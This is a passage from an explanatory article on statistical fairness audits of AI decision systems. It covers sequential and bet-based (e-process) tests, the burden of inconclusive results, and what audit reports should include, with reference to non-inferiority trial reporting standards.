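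Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed an audit that compares, after every query, how well the results so far fit a gap inside the margin and a gap beyond it. The audit stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other. They audited models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using a margin of 5 points and a limit of 4,000 queries, and repeated each audit 20 times. In the table, "selection" is the gap between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income, and "true positives" is the same gap among people who actually have a high income.

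| True gap | Measure | Average queries | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | selection | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 9.2 points | selection | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 8.2 points | true positives | 2,492 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 7.5 points | true positives | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2.0 points | true positives | 2,711 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.9 points | true positives | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

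The method is very efficient when the gap is far beyond the margin, but it often fails to reach a verdict when the gap is close to the margin. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also tested an audit that always used its full allowance of queries, and it was right at least 95% of the time. This comparison makes stopping early look worse than it is, because for the gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points the full allowance covered all 3,362 high earners in the data, so the audit calculated the gap exactly instead of estimating it.

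They borrowed their stopping points from a simpler kind of test, so they don't claim an exact limit on the error rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses an e-process, a method that works like a series of bets and does have such a limit.

Suppose an auditor draws pairs of qualified applicants, one from each group, and starts with an imaginary $1. The auditor bets against the claim that the system rejects group B at most 5 points more often than group A. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the money by:

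1 + 0.5 × (result − 0.05)

The result is 1 if the system rejects only the applicant from group B, −1 if it rejects only the one from group A, and 0 otherwise. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and call the gap material as soon as the total reaches $20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. Reaching $20 typically takes about 50 pairs if the gap is 25 points, with the system rejecting only group B's applicant in 30% of pairs and only group A's in 5%.

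An auditor can turn bets of this kind into a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses such a sequence to audit labeled data. The auditor can then apply the three-verdict rule at any time, although the intervals are usually wider than an ordinary interval from the same data. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops e-processes for equivalence tests, which would also let an auditor stop early with a verdict of negligible.

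### Who bears the risk of an inconclusive result?

While a result is inconclusive, someone has to accept the risk of being wrong. If the organization keeps using the system, the risk falls on the people it may be treating unfairly. If the organization has to withdraw the system, the organization bears the loss, and people who would have benefited may lose out too if the system was in fact fair.

The choice of test can settle this without any discussion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If auditors presume that a system complies until the data show otherwise, its owner has a reason to release as little data as possible. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes such a test. It starts by assuming that the gap is inside the margin, so passing it is not evidence that the gap is small.

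According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, New York's hiring law calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, an employer with a fair tool could keep adding data and never get a significant result confirming that the tool is fair.

Huang and Hooker would place the burden on the company, because it controls the system. This seems right in general, but the burden can be impossible for a small employer to meet. In the earlier example with 60 qualified applicants from one group and 5,000 from the other, the 90% interval extends about 8.5 points on each side of the estimate. With a margin of 5 points, the employer couldn't show that the gap was negligible even if the observed gap were zero.

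It would be unreasonable to treat that employer as though it had discriminated, or to let it advertise a pass. If many employers use the same software, the vendor could combine their records. Until there is enough data, a person could review the system's rejections of applicants who look qualified. Huang and Hooker recommend collecting more data or following an escalation procedure that the parties agreed in advance. The procedure should include a deadline, or an organization could stay in the inconclusive category indefinitely.

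Regulators can also use separate tests for early warnings and formal violations, as Tang and colleagues propose. In one of their simulations, half of 26 small subgroups had gaps well beyond the margin. The test for violations detected 19% of those gaps, and on average 4% of its flags were false. The most sensitive early-warning test detected 58%, but on average 16% of its flags were false.

### What should an audit report include?

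An extension of CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting medical trials, has for years covered equivalence trials and non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin. According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, the extension requires reports to include the margin, how the researchers chose it, the sample size calculation, and whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided.

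Justifying the margin is the hardest part, and many researchers leave it out. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* found that most reports of non-inferiority trials gave the margin, but only a quarter justified it. The verdict also depends on the type of interval. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation* reanalysed trials using two-sided 95% intervals, and five conclusions changed where the original researchers had used a less strict standard. In a trial comparing antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, a one-sided interval had concealed a 27-point difference in favor of surgery.

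A fairness audit needs much the same information, along with some that is specific to comparing groups:

- the decision, the cutoff and the measure, with separate results for errors that cause different harms
- the margin, the reason for it, and evidence that the organization set it before seeing the results
- each group's rate, the number of people behind that rate, and how many records lack group labels
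- every gap the auditor examined, with its interval, the confidence level, the method of calculation, and any adjustments
- how often the auditor checked the data, and the rule for stopping
- the sample size needed to show that a gap is negligible
- the verdict, and what the organization will do if it is inconclusive.

A report could also give the smallest margin at which each gap would still count as negligible, so that readers can apply their own standard. In Anterior's unadjusted results, that margin is about 1.7 points for sex and age, 2.8 for income and 4.8 for race. After the main adjustments, the margin for race rises to as much as 5.8 points, which is close to the software's entire error rate.
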